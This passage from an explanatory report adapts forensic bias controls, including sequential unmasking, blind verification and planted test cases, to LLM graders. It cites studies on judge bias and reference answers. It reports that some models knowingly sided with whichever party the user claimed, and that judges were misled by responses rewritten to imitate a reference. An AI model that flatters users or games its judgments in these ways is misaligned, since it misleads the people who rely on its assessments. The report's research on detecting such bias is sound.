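Christian and Mazor then gave the models a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy of themselves. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen used the tool in 30% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 24%. The models did not always redact the prompt properly. With the same instruction, GPT-4.1 never named the person's race or gender, but 33% of its prompts contained pronouns that revealed the gender, as did 78% of Qwen's. Some prompts also left out the question.

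The researchers therefore also gave the models the answer of a properly blinded copy. Both models usually followed it. Their answers were then closer to the blind ones than with no instruction, and they no longer significantly favoured any group.

The blinded copy worked less well against sycophancy. In 60 disputes between two people, the models read both sides' accounts and decided who was right. Both models strongly favoured whichever side the user claimed. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic made it significantly biased against the user. The blinded copy received the same accounts with random letters in place of "my side" and "their side". GPT-4.1 followed the copy's answer in 83% of cases when that answer favoured the user and 76% when it did not. The figures for Qwen were 94% and 89%, but the researchers also report an overall rate of 85%, which does not fit because it is lower than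 both.

Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic. The models gave the copy's answer less weight when it went against the user, but they need not have intended to please the user. The label "my side" may have continued to influence the final answer.

A grading pipeline can use the blinded copy's verdict directly instead of letting the informed model make the final decision. This also requires one fewer call to the model. A program with fixed rules can do the redaction, so the result does not depend on how well the model redacts its own prompt.

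Newer models may follow instructions to ignore information more reliably than these two. Warnings also had mixed results with the LLM judges that Kapetanovic et al. and Brown et al. tested. Removing the biasing information is better when it can be done cleanly, but telling the grader to ignore it is still worth trying when the grader needs the text that contains it.

### Scores with and without the author's name

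Many developers hide from the grader which model wrote an answer. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (Pardasani and Singh, 2026) measures how much this matters. Three models answered 58 questions, half factual and half about politics or preferences. Seven judges scored the stored answers with and without the name of the model that wrote them. No judge scored its own answers, which left 18 pairs of judge and answering model.

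The name made a statistically significant difference in one of the 18 pairs for the factual questions and in two for the other questions. At the usual threshold of 0.05, chance alone would produce about two such results in 36 comparisons, and none of the three remains significant after a Bonferroni correction.

Pardasani and Singh found larger differences in smaller groups of questions. On questions about the international contest over computer chips, for example, the judge GLM 5.1 changed its scores for the Indian model Sarvam M by an average of seven points (p = 0.025). But dividing the questions into more groups makes chance findings more likely. The direction of the changes is also unclear, because the text describes positive gaps as higher scores after the name was revealed, while the formula subtracts the named score from the anonymous one, so a positive gap would mean a lower score.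 The study also had no second anonymous run to measure noise.

Pardasani and Singh conclude that hiding names is necessary to prevent some biases. Their data are too weak to establish this, but they also do not show that names are harmless. The earlier experiments with source labels are better evidence that a name can influence judgments, especially when quality is a matter of taste.

They also propose a way for outsiders to check that a judge chose its score before learning the author's name. The judge combines its score with a secret random number, called a salt, and computes a hash, a short code that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. It publishes the hash on a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter. The author's identity becomes public only after this step. The judge then publishes the score and the salt, so anyone can recompute the hash and confirm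 that the score has not changed. Without the salt, an outsider could discover the score early by hashing every possible score.

This protocol proves that the score came before the public announcement, but not that the judge was blind. The operator could have told the judge the name privately, or the judge could have recognised the author's style. Pardasani and Singh acknowledge the problem of style. Within one company, an ordinary log that nobody can edit would serve the same purpose as the blockchain.

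### When redaction fails

A visible gap can be informative. Suppose a program replaces every earlier score with "[removed]". Only revised answers have an earlier score, so the judge can tell which answers someone has already rejected. The program should instead omit the field and use the same template for every item.

*A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models* leaves a model out of the ranking for any question it failed to answer. This hides the failure from the judges, but a model that fails mostly on hard questions may then look better than it is. The program should record these failures separately and count them when it combines the results.

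The remaining content can also reveal what the program removed. Cuccarese gives the example of a smartphone company worth $3 trillion, which is obviously Apple even without its name. An analyst can round such figures, express them relative to the rest of the industry, or delete them, but each option loses some information.

Style is harder to hide. A program can standardise headings and bullet points if the rubric does not reward formatting, but rewriting the sentences could remove an error or clarify a confusing answer, and the judge would then be grading different work. Some models may also recognise their own writing, which no change to the surrounding prompt can prevent. Handwriting examiners face the same difficulty with a suicide note, because covering the words would also hide the handwriting.

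A developer can test for such leaks by asking a separate model to guess the hidden fact from the redacted input. If there are two equally common authors and the model identifies the right one much more than half the time, the redaction has failed to hide the author. The developer then cannot assume the judge is blind, although the judge's verdicts may still not depend on the author.

Redaction can also remove meaning that the grader needs. Some chemical names describe a molecule's structure, and the ending "-mab" identifies a drug as a monoclonal antibody, so replacing these names with codes would hide useful facts. In the tenants' example, the grader couldn't tell which country's law applies if "Leeds" were replaced with "[city]". Using "a city in England" instead would hide the exact location but still identify the country.

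Placeholders can add meaning too. *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced model names with "Expert" and a number. The word applied to every model, so it could not give one an advantage over another, but it might have changed how generously the judges scored them all. A neutral label such as "Answer A" is less likely to affect scores in this way.

Developers can measure how much useful information a redaction removes. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method for models that answer questions. The model answers each question twice, once with the original text and once with placeholders in place of personal details. A program then restores the details in the second answer and scores both answers against the same reference. For a grader, the developer would instead compare its verdicts on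 the original and redacted inputs with known correct verdicts. If redaction lowers accuracy only on items that depend on location, for example, it is probably removing too much information about location.

Some information is both necessary and biasing, so the context manager can't withhold it altogether and has to decide when to reveal it. The NIST group gives the example of a disease that affected a person's movements between the dates of two handwriting samples. The examiner needs to know about the disease because it could explain differences between the samples, but knowing could also make the examiner too ready to dismiss differences that point to another writer.

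## Revealing information in stages

Forensic scientists can use sequential unmasking when information is both necessary and biasing. The examiner records a first judgment before seeing that information.

### Sequential unmasking

In *Sequential Unmasking*, Krane, Ford and colleagues (2008) proposed revealing information in stages during DNA testing. DNA from a crime scene is often scarce, damaged or a mixture from several people, so analysts have to decide how many people contributed to a sample and whether the test missed anything. An analyst who already knows the suspect's profile may decide these questions in whatever way makes the suspect fit.

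The procedure has five steps. (An allele is one of the variants that people can have at a particular place in their DNA.)

1. The analyst lists the alleles in the crime-scene sample, estimates the number of contributors, and judges how likely it is that the test missed some of their alleles.
2. The analyst writes down which alleles would include or exclude a person as a possible contributor.
3. The analyst sees the profile of anyone whose DNA should be in the sample, such as the victim of a sexual assault, and updates the list for the unknown contributor.
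4. The laboratory calculates how common people who fit the list are in the population.
5. Only then does the analyst see the suspect's profile and check it against the list.

The second step commits the analyst to a standard for a match before anyone knows whether the suspect meets it. Krane and colleagues argue that the procedure is practical because laboratories already interpret samples this way when they have no suspect and must search a database.

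The biologist Jeffrey Wells agreed with the principle but objected that nobody knew how often this bias affected DNA analysis, so nobody could tell whether the new procedure had helped. Krane and colleagues replied that expectations influence human judgment in many fields, and that it would be foolish to assume DNA analysts were immune. Another commentator, Brent Ostrum, then checked the studies they cited and found that several had tested only students, and that one study of 180 mental health experts had found no significant bias. Wells's objection still applies, because researchers have done little since then to measure the bias directly.

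### Limits on changing a first reading

The 2008 procedure let examiners change their first reading as often as they liked after seeing the reference material, provided they documented the changes. In *Context Management Toolbox*, Dror and colleagues objected that documentation makes a biased change visible but does not prevent it. They did not want to forbid all changes either, because the reference material can alert an examiner to a real mistake. Linear Sequential Unmasking (LSU), their 2015 revision, is a compromise:

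1. The examiner studies the trace evidence alone and documents it.
2. The examiner records a level of confidence in this analysis, as a number, in words or with a colour code.
3. The examiner sees the reference material, as late as possible.
4. The examiner can then revise the first analysis only within limits.

Dror and colleagues suggest several possible limits. A laboratory could cap the number of changes or the proportion of the analysis that can change. It could let examiners add to their first analysis but not delete anything. Or the limit could depend on confidence, so that an examiner can revise a tentative finding fairly easily but can change a confident one only after a blind review by another examiner, or not at all.

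The Mayfield case shows how much the choice of rule matters. A rule permitting only additions would have blocked Green's five changes to his first reading but allowed the five false features he added. A cap of two revisions, if it counted additions, would have stopped most of the changes and most of the additions. The effect of a rule based on confidence would have depended on how sure Green was of his first reading, and the rule would have needed a separate limit on additions.

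If an examiner records low confidence in their reading of much of the trace, the laboratory knows before the comparison that the risk of error is high. It can then ask several examiners to study the trace independently and agree on a reading before any of them sees the reference material. After the comparison, the laboratory can count how many of the changes affected findings the examiner had been confident about.

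Some laboratories and researchers already use part of this procedure. Dror reports that after the Mayfield error, the FBI Laboratory put more emphasis on working from the evidence to the suspect. In the fingerprint study *Measuring What Latent Fingerprint Examiners Consider Sufficient Information for Individualization Determinations*, examiners marked the latent print's features and decided whether it was good enough to use before they saw the known print. But descriptions of the procedure can omit the limits on revision. For example, NIST's lexicon entry *Linear Sequential Unmasking (LSU)* defines the procedure by the order in which examiners see documents and does not mention confidence or limits on revision.

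### What tests on examiners have found

One of the few direct tests of viewing order favoured the opposite order. In *Cognitive Human Factors and Forensic Document Examiner Methods and Procedures*, Merlino, Dahir and colleagues (2020) asked 85 document examiners to judge whether questioned signatures were genuine or forged. Each examiner made 20 comparisons with six known signatures. In half of them, the examiner saw the questioned signature alone before seeing it beside the known ones, and in the other half the known signatures came first.

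The examiners were right in 81.0% of cases when they saw the questioned signature first and 94.8% when they saw the known signatures first. This gap is almost as large as the one between simple signatures (80.7%) and complex ones (95.2%). In an earlier report on the same project, Merlino, Al Namer and colleagues (2019) found a similar gap among 28 people without forensic training, who scored 64.4% and 79.8%.

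This result seriously challenges the assumption that studying the evidence first always improves accuracy. But the experiment tested only part of LSU. The examiners did not document the questioned signature before seeing the known ones, and no rule limited how they could revise their first impressions. They also heard nothing about the case that might have made them expect a match.

Signatures may also be a special case. Known signatures show how much a person's writing normally varies, and an examiner who has studied this variation may find a forgery easier to spot. Seeing the known signatures first also gave the examiners extra time with six signatures, compared with only one in the recommended order.

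In the 2019 report's "Sequential Unmask" condition, participants judged a questioned signature alone and then with one to six known signatures, added one at a time. The examiners' accuracy was 74.8%, but this figure can't be fairly compared with those for the other conditions because the signatures varied between them. About 28% of the examiners' decisions changed when the first known signature appeared and 34% when the second did, but no more than 3% changed from the fourth onwards. These changes are not evidence of bias, because the initial decisions were largely guesses made with nothing to compare the signature with.

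Staging could also introduce bias, because people may stick to a judgment once they have recorded it. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* (Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which students acting as jurors gave a tentative verdict and later a final one. Those who had first said "guilty" were more likely to convict. Some agreement is expected when the same person gives both verdicts, but Otgaar and colleagues report that the first verdict influenced the second.

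They also surveyed 52 legal psychologists about the best order for reviewing evidence in an invented child abuse case. About a third would read the transcript of the child's interview first, then watch the recording, and finally read the suspect's statement. Nearly as many would start with the recording. Some considered the recording the most accurate evidence, while others worried that the child's visible emotions would bias them. LSU-E's criteria cannot produce a single order if experts rate the same item differently.

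When CSAFE publicised the LSU-E worksheet, its developers were still looking for laboratories to help test how well it worked. The case for staging therefore rests mainly on evidence that reference material can distort an examiner's reading, as it did in the Mayfield case, rather than on evidence that staging improves accuracy.

### How reference answers can mislead judges

LLM judges often receive a reference answer because it tends to make them more accurate. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Curse of Knowledge*, tested whether it also makes them easier to mislead. They took 1,056 pairs of responses in which one response was known to be better, and had a language model write a reference answer for each pair. A model then rewrote the worse response to share features of the reference, within limits meant to preserve the response's meaning. Six judges scored the responses with and without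 the reference. The table shows how often they gave the better response the higher score.

| Judge | Original pairs, no reference | Original pairs, with reference | Rewritten pairs, no reference | Rewritten pairs, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 67.1% | 69.8% | 60.9% | 60.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.2% | 74.0% | 59.7% | 58.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.5% | 70.6% | 56.7% | 56.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 68.6% | 72.6% | 62.1% | 61.0% |
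| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.3% | 72.9% | 64.3% | 59.8% |
| o4-mini | 73.6% | 76.3% | 64.9% | 63.9% |

The reference raised every judge's accuracy on the original pairs and lowered it on the rewritten ones. Rewriting the responses caused most of the drop, since accuracy fell by 6 to 11 points even without a reference. Some responses may also have improved when rewritten, in which case the judges were right to raise their scores. Adding the reference lowered accuracy on the rewritten pairs by a further 4.5 points for DeepSeek-R1. For every other judge, the further drop was less than 2 points and could be noise.

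Whether a reference helps overall depends on how many responses imitate it. If the figures in the table are accurate, showing DeepSeek-R1 the reference would lower its overall accuracy when more than about 11% of pairs resembled the rewritten ones. For DeepSeek-V3, the threshold would be about 74%.

The effect was larger on some harder tasks. In one, judges looked for the error in a solution to a mathematics Olympiad problem, with the official solution as a reference. After a model rewrote the flawed solutions to look more like the official ones, QwQ-32B failed to locate 47% of the errors, compared with 11% for unaltered solutions, counting only failures on errors it had located before. Li, Wang and colleagues call this solution fixation. The official solutions were correct, so checking the reference for mistakes would not have prevented it.

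QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, which write out long reasoning before they answer, were generally more susceptible than the judges that do not, so longer reasoning may not overcome the problem. However, all six judges are now old, and developers should repeat the test on current ones.

A score attached to the reference can also influence the judge. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) had five judges score nearly 4,800 responses from 1 to 5, first without a reference answer and then with one labelled as worth 5. Adding the reference changed between 35% and 49% of each judge's scores. Most of the judges then agreed more closely with human scores, so many of the changes were probably improvements.

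When references were labelled with scores from 1 to 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen3 models tended to give responses the same score as the reference. Li, Dou and colleagues had a model write a new reference for each score, so both the text and the label changed, and the experiment cannot show which one influenced the judges' scores. They recommend using only full-mark references. This is sensible, but it does not address solution fixation, since the official Olympiad solutions presumably deserved full marks too.

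Sometimes the judge's prompt contains the expected result. In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) had nine AI models describe animations of two moving triangles. The clips show one triangle tricking or persuading the other, one chasing the other, or both drifting at random. Three LLM judges rated how much intention each description attributed to the triangles, from 0 to 5, and how well it fitted the clip.

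An audit found that the judges' prompt included the type of clip, a summary of its script and an expected score based on the average human rating. Zhang and colleagues were comparing the models with those same human averages, so the expected score made the comparison partly circular. They removed the expected score and had the same judges rescore the same descriptions. For clips with trickery or persuasion, the average intention rating fell from 2.46 to 2.31. The median ratings and the main conclusions did not change.

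The audit is reassuring about the expected score, but it did not test the effect of the clip type or script. Zhang and colleagues kept both because the human raters in the original research had also known them. A judge needs the script to decide whether a description fits the clip. But it needs only the description to rate how much intention the description attributes to the triangles, so it could record that rating before seeing the script.

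### A staged procedure for graders

The procedure below adapts LSU to an AI grader. Each stage is one call to the model in a new session, and a program stores the results.

1. **The response alone.** The grader receives the grading question, the task and the response. It lists its findings, quotes the passage behind each one and states its confidence. It also writes down what evidence would show each finding to be wrong, much as the DNA analyst lists in advance what would exclude a suspect. Finally, it gives a provisional score.
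2. **The reference and rubric.** The grader receives the same material with the reference answer, the rubric and the list of findings, but not the earlier confidence levels or score. It keeps each finding or proposes a change, adds any new findings with its confidence in them, and applies the rubric.
3. **Further context.** The grader receives any other information that it needs but that might bias it, such as earlier messages in the conversation. It can again propose changes.

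The program checks every proposed change against a revision rule:

- If confidence in the finding was below 80%, the grader can change it by citing a specific passage in the new material that contradicts it.
- If confidence was 80% or higher, a fresh grader judges the point without seeing the original finding or the proposed change. The finding changes only if the fresh grader's judgment supports the change.
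- A new fault must be an actual error in the response or an omission that the rubric penalises. Being different from the reference answer is not a fault.
- If more than half of the findings change at any stage, a person reviews the item.

These thresholds are starting points. A grader that reports 90% confidence may be right much less than 90% of the time, so a developer should compare its stated confidence with its accuracy on items with known answers. If the grader reports low confidence in most of its first-stage findings, the program can run that stage several more times before revealing the reference, much as Dror and colleagues suggest using several examiners.

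Suppose a renter in Leeds asks the tenants' advice service how much notice her landlord must give to end her tenancy so that he can sell the flat. The assistant replies that he must give two months' written notice, and that she does not have to leave until a court orders it. Suppose the law used to require two months but now requires four, and that the landlord also needs a legally recognised reason. The rubric starts at 5 points and deducts two for a wrong notice period and one for any other legal error or missing essential point.

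| Finding | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two months' notice | Correct (55% confident) | Wrong | Wrong |
| Notice must be in writing | Correct (95%) | Correct | Correct |
| She can stay until a court orders her to leave | Correct (90%) | Correct, after a blind check | Correct |
| The answer does not say that the landlord needs a legal reason | Not noticed | Missing essential point (70%) | Already covered |
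| Score | 4 (provisional) | 2 | 3 |

In the second stage, the reference answer gives the notice period as four months. The grader was unsure of its first finding and can cite the sentence that contradicts it, so the program accepts the change. The grader also notices that the answer omits the need for a legal reason, which is essential under the rubric.

The grader then proposes marking the advice about courts as wrong because the housing lawyer's answer does not mention it. Solution fixation could produce this kind of mistake. The grader was confident in its first finding, so the program sends the question and this piece of advice to a fresh grader that can look up the law. The fresh grader confirms that the advice is correct, so the original finding stands. Without the revision rule, the answer would have lost another point and scored 1.

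In the third stage, the grader sees the earlier messages in the conversation, including one in which the assistant had already explained that the landlord needs a legal reason. The grader cites that message and withdraws its criticism of the omission, which raises the score to 3.

Keeping all three scores lets the developer see how much each stage changes the result. Here, the reference lowered the score by two points for good reasons, so a large change doesn't necessarily indicate bias. But if the second stage often lowers scores for answers that experts consider correct, the grader may be relying too heavily on the reference.

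### One conversation or several

A developer could run all three stages in a single conversation, which would be simpler and cheaper. But the first findings would appear there as the model's own earlier statements, and the model might defend them. Khullar and colleagues found that models judged their own code leniently, which supports this concern, but they did not test whether judges defend their own verdicts.

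New sessions reduce this problem but do not eliminate it, because the list of findings is still an earlier judgment. The list should at least leave out the provisional score. Kapetanovic and colleagues found that most of the judges they tested lowered their scores after seeing a random earlier score. The prompt presented that score as a genuine evaluation, much as a second stage would present the score from the first.

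A stricter version would show the second grader none of the first grader's findings and have the program check the two results for suspicious differences. The first judgment could not then influence the second, but the second grader would read the response with the reference already in view, which staging is meant to avoid. Passing on the findings without the score seems a reasonable compromise for most purposes, but nobody has tested which version is more accurate.

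### When to show the rubric

In the earlier inventory, the rubric was rated low for biasing power, and the grader would have seen it from the start. But if its details are held back until the second stage, the grader may first notice a serious fault in the response that no criterion covers. Developers often discover, once they read real responses, that they forgot a criterion or described one badly.

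*Curse of Knowledge* gives some support for this. When grading creative writing, judges with a rubric were more likely to raise the score of a response rewritten to exploit gaps in the rubric. They also tended to give similar scores on different criteria, even when a response was clearly weaker on some of them.

A long rubric can overload a judge as well. In one test on role-playing dialogues with up to 20 faults, judges that assessed all the criteria together found no more than about 15. Assessing each criterion separately removed this limit, but the judges then reported one or two faults even in dialogues that had none. A developer with a long rubric could therefore split the second stage into several calls, but would need to check for false alarms.

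A grader that sees the rubric late may spend the first stage on things that do not matter, such as tone. The first call should therefore include the grading question, which in the tenants' example is how correct and complete the legal content is. If responses repeatedly show a fault that the rubric omits, the developer should revise the rubric and regrade all the responses. Letting the grader invent criteria for individual responses would make the scores inconsistent.

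### The cost of staging

Staging makes grading more expensive because each stage repeats the earlier material. Suppose the task is 100 tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), the response 500, the reference 400, the rubric 200 and the further context 1,000. A single call would need 2,200 tokens of input. If the list of findings adds 200 tokens to each of the later stages, the three stages would need 600, 1,400 and 2,400 tokens, for a total of 4,400, or twice as many. The grader also has to write three sets of findings, and blind checks of confident findings add to the expense.

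Staging is unnecessary for many tasks. If the correct answer is a single number, the grader only has to check that the response matches it, which a program can often do. Staging is more promising for proofs, essays, legal advice and other work that can be good in several ways, because a correct response may look quite different from the reference answer. The third stage is needed only when there is further context to reveal.

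The first stage is also less useful when the grader knows too little about the subject to assess the response without the reference. The grader can still record what the response claims, which makes it harder to misread the response later to fit the reference, but most of the findings will depend on the reference.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have tested whether staged disclosure makes LLM judges more accurate. The closest studies compare judges with and without a piece of information. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language teaching, compared two judge prompts that included a reference answer with two that did not. Its developers chose a prompt that includes the reference and states that other answers can also be valid. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three judges grade Thai bar exam essays with either the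 model answer or the marking rules removed. Such comparisons can measure how much a judge depends on a piece of information, but not whether it would do better if it saw that information later.

A direct test would have the same judge grade the same responses in four ways:

- One call with all the information.
- Three calls, each with all the information, in which the judge reviews its earlier findings.
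- Three staged calls with no limits on revision.
- Three staged calls with the revision rule.

The second condition is essential because a staged judge has three chances to examine each response and might beat a single call simply by doing more work. Comparing the two staged conditions would show whether the revision rule helps or merely preserves early mistakes. The blind checks in the last condition also add work, which the researchers would need to allow for, for example by giving the other conditions extra calls.

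The responses should include correct answers that differ from the reference and wrong answers that resemble it, since staging should help most with these. They should also include ordinary responses, to test whether staging loses the accuracy that a reference normally provides. Some references should contain errors, so the ground truth must not depend on the reference.

If staging changed as many verdicts as the context did in the earlier example of a paired test, detecting a gain of four percentage points would take about 590 responses of each kind. The researchers should also count how many verdicts change from right to wrong, and how many from wrong to right, between the first stage and the last. A reference that corrects many wrong findings and spoils few right ones is useful, even if it changes a large share of the scores. Running the staged version both in new sessions and in one continuous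 conversation would show whether judges do stick to their first verdicts.

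## Repeating judgments blind and planting known cases

A laboratory can withhold irrelevant information from its examiners and still not know whether their answers are correct, because the true answers in real cases are not known. Some laboratories therefore have a second examiner repeat a judgment blind, or add invented cases with known answers to the ordinary workload. Researchers have also proposed evidence line-ups, which mix the suspect's sample with samples from people known to be innocent. Developers can adapt all three methods to AI graders.

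### A second examiner who does not know the first result

In an ordinary check, the second examiner can read the first examiner's notes and conclusion. CSAFE's *A Study on Improving Forensic Decision Making* explains that blind verification hides the conclusion, so the laboratory has two independent decisions to compare. Blind re-examination also hides the biasing context, because two examiners who both know that the suspect confessed may agree for the same bad reason.

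Second examiners seem less likely to disagree when they know the first examiner's result. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, found only one study of verification in firearms work, where examiners decide whether the same gun fired two bullets or cartridge cases. In that study, the odds that the second examiner disagreed were five times as high when that examiner didn't know the first result. If examiners disagreed in 4% of non-blind checks, for example, they would disagree in about 17% of blind ones. The effect was stronger when the first examiner had the higher professional status.

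The study used real cases with unknown answers, so it cannot show how many of the extra disagreements exposed errors. But it suggests that agreement in an ordinary check is weak evidence that the first examiner was right. Scurich and Albright go further and call such checks worse than ineffective, because they give the impression that two people reached the same conclusion independently.

### Houston's planted cases

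The Houston Forensic Science Center, which mainly serves the city's police, began planting test cases in 2015. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes the procedure. A quality team, separate from the examiners, invents a suspect and an offence and prepares evidence with a known answer. The team packages the evidence as the police would and submits the request in the name of a real officer who has agreed to this. By 2018, the center aimed for planted cases to equal 5% of each section's monthly casework.

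A context manager makes blind testing easier. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* calls a case management system a precondition for it, because case managers stand between analysts and whoever requests the work.

By the end of 2018, the laboratory had completed 901 cases in the programme, all satisfactorily. Of these, 40 were blind verifications, in which the examiners knew they were taking part, and the other 861 were secret tests. Analysts recognised 51 of the secret tests, or about 6%, from clues such as unusually neat handwriting on forms and fingerprints on a crowbar where nobody would normally hold it. The laboratory gives analysts a coffee-shop gift card for spotting a test and charges them a dollar for a wrong guess. It uses their reasons for suspecting a test to make later ones more realistic.

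The planted cases also tested the steps around the analysis. In one, a supervisor and an analyst both missed a ticked box asking for a fingerprint examination, so the laboratory added another check. Hundl and colleagues still count every case as satisfactory, so the perfect score does not mean that nothing went wrong.

The definition of success matters even more in firearms work. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports on 51 planted cases. The quality team marked many of the bullets and cartridge cases with ultraviolet ink, invisible during the examination, to record which gun had fired them. Examiners never matched items from different guns or excluded items from the same gun. But they called 119 of 386 true matches (31%) and 106 of 143 true non-matches (74%) inconclusive. The laboratory accepts an inconclusive answer if the evidence is poor enough to justify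 it.

Finding no false matches in 143 comparisons also does not rule out a false match rate of up to about 2%, even if all the comparisons were independent. They were not, because a single case could supply many comparisons of items from the same guns, so the true rate could be higher.

Scurich and Albright argue that tests should score every answer, including inconclusive ones, and should vary in difficulty. Commercial firearms tests, which examiners know are tests, usually produce error rates of 1% or less. In 2023, one such test included three bullets fired by a different gun from the reference bullet, and examiners wrongly reported a match in 19.2% of these comparisons. Some had assumed there must be a match somewhere. One examiner who made this mistake had his conclusions verified by a colleague who already knew them. An easy test can therefore make examiners look much more accurate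 than they are, even if they don't know they are being tested.

Few other laboratories have published results from similar programmes. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Costa Rica* (2025), the questioned documents section of Costa Rica's forensic laboratory ran a pilot that combined training, Linear Sequential Unmasking and blind proficiency tests, and published an article about it in December 2024. The department describes the pilot as a foundation for wider use but gives no figures for accuracy, time or cost, so its account shows only that a working laboratory could combine these measures.

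### Evidence line-ups

In an evidence line-up, the examiner compares the trace with several samples without knowing which is the suspect's. The others, called fillers, come from people who could not have left the trace. Incriminating information about the suspect should influence the examiner less, because the examiner does not know which sample it concerns. If the examiner matches the trace to a filler, the error is also clear immediately, even in a real case.

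In *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?*, Rath, Rocha and colleagues (2025) tested line-ups on 347 undergraduates who had watched a two-and-a-half-minute training video. Each student judged eight fingerprints from a supposed crime scene. Some compared each print with the suspect's print alone, and others with the suspect's print and three similar filler prints.

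| Student's answer | Suspect alone, guilty | Suspect alone, innocent | Line-up, guilty | Line-up, innocent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect's print matches | 67.7% | 35.7% | 38.5% | 13.2% |
| A filler matches | – | – | 40.8% | 60.1% |
| No match | 32.3% | 64.3% | 20.7% | 26.7% |

With line-ups, students made far fewer false matches to innocent suspects, but only because they chose fillers instead. They made more false matches overall and missed more guilty suspects. Students were 1.9 times as likely to match a guilty suspect as an innocent one with the standard method, and 2.9 times as likely with a line-up. They were 2.0 times as likely to answer "no match" for an innocent suspect as for a guilty one with the standard method, but only 1.3 times as likely with a line-up, so that answer became less informative.

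The students were also more overconfident with line-ups, even though they learned of their mistakes whenever they chose a filler. A second experiment with forensic science students had the same result. Trained examiners would probably choose fillers much less often. The first experiment also included no incriminating story, so it did not test whether line-ups protect against context.

### Repeating a grader's verdicts

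A developer can check an AI grader by taking a random sample of its verdicts and having the same work judged again in new, blind sessions. The program that prepares the inputs should build the second one from the original record rather than copy the first. If an item number revealed the author's name the first time, a copy would reveal it again, and the two verdicts might agree because the name influenced both.

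Suppose context spoils 5% of verdicts and a blind repeat exposes every spoiled verdict. The chance of finding none in n repeats is 0.95ⁿ. With 59 repeats this is 0.048, so the developer has about a 95% chance of catching at least one. For the same chance, the developer needs 119 repeats if they expose only half of the spoiled verdicts, or 299 if context spoils only 1% of verdicts and repeats expose them all.

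A blind repeat can disagree with the first verdict even when context had no effect. Some judges disagree with themselves on about 5% of items when the input is identical, which would produce about three disagreements in 59 repeats. The developer should therefore also rerun each sampled item with its original context, as a control. If the control runs disagree with the first verdicts 5% of the time and the blind runs 10% of the time, context probably accounts for the difference. Reliably distinguishing those two rates takes more than 400 items, so 59 repeats are better suited to finding a suspicious case than to measuring how common such cases are.

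### What agreement proves

The meaning of agreement depends on what the two judgments had in common.

| Second judgment | What disagreement can reveal | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same input | Noise | Any error that the model repeats |
| Same model, blind | Noise and context contamination | Errors that the model makes even when blind |
| Another developer's model, blind | The above, and errors peculiar to one model | Errors that both models make |

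A model that prefers long answers will probably prefer them again in a fresh session, so a blind repeat would reproduce the biased judgment. A second model from another developer may not share that preference, but both models can learn the same biases, for instance from similar training data.

High agreement between judges can be a sign that they make the same errors. Suppose two judges give pass-or-fail verdicts and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of items, and about 94% of the agreed verdicts are right. If they are both wrong on 12% of items, they agree on 84%, but only about 86% of the agreed verdicts are right. A developer who chose a second judge because it usually agreed with the first could therefore have a poor check on the first judge's errors.

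Experiments described earlier suggest that some kinds of contamination affect models from several developers. All four models that Germani and Spitale tested in 2025 agreed less with statements attributed to a person from China. In the 2026 experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues, seeing a random failing score lowered the average ratings of judges from six developers. Averaging across all eight judges would still have left the ratings about 0.25 points below the blind ratings.

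Judges don't share every bias. For example, Guerra and colleagues found that other agents' replies pushed Mistral's and Gemma's ratings in opposite directions. But all these results are averages, and two judges can have the same average bias without making mistakes on the same items. A developer can measure how much their mistakes overlap by giving both judges work with known answers and counting how often both are wrong. If each is wrong on 20% of items, both would be wrong on about 4% if their errors were independent, so a much higher rate means their errors are correlated.

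### Panels of judges

Some developers use a panel of models. *LLM-FACETS* (2026), an evaluation framework, has judges from different developers score the same input independently. It treats widely spread scores as a sign of a contested case and uses a statistical test to identify "rogue" judges. The spread is useful for choosing which items to investigate, but automatically discarding the outlier would be risky, because it may be the only judge that is right if context has misled the rest of the panel.

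Using every judge on every answer is expensive. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) tests a cheaper method in which the judges take turns. Five models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered the same questions and scored their own and one another's answers. On the 80 questions of MT-Bench, three different models came first depending on the judge. Qwen 2.5 7B tied for first place under its own scores but came last under those of the whole panel.

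Zhu and colleagues treat each score as a sum:

score = model's average from the panel + question effect + answer effect + judge's offset + noise

A judge's offset is how much more generous or strict that judge is than the panel average. Asking more questions does not remove this offset if the same judge scores them all.

The table compares four ways of using five judge calls per question. Here a, j and e are the variances of the answer effect, the judges' offsets and the noise, n is the number of questions and B is the number of calls per question. The last column shows how often the top-ranked model differed from the full panel's choice when the researchers repeatedly drew samples from their MT-Bench data.

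| Method | Variance, apart from the question effect | Different top model |
|---|---|---|
| One judge scores five answers | j + (a + e)/(nB) | 51.3% |
| A randomly chosen judge scores each of five answers | (a + j + e)/(nB) | 32.8% |
| All five judges score one answer | (5a + e)/(nB) | 27.2% |
| Five judges take turns on five answers | (a + e)/(nB) | 20.0% |

Taking turns works best because the offsets cancel and the developer still sees five different answers. It had no advantage over the other panel methods on MindEval, a test of mental health support, where all three methods always chose the same top model as the full panel.

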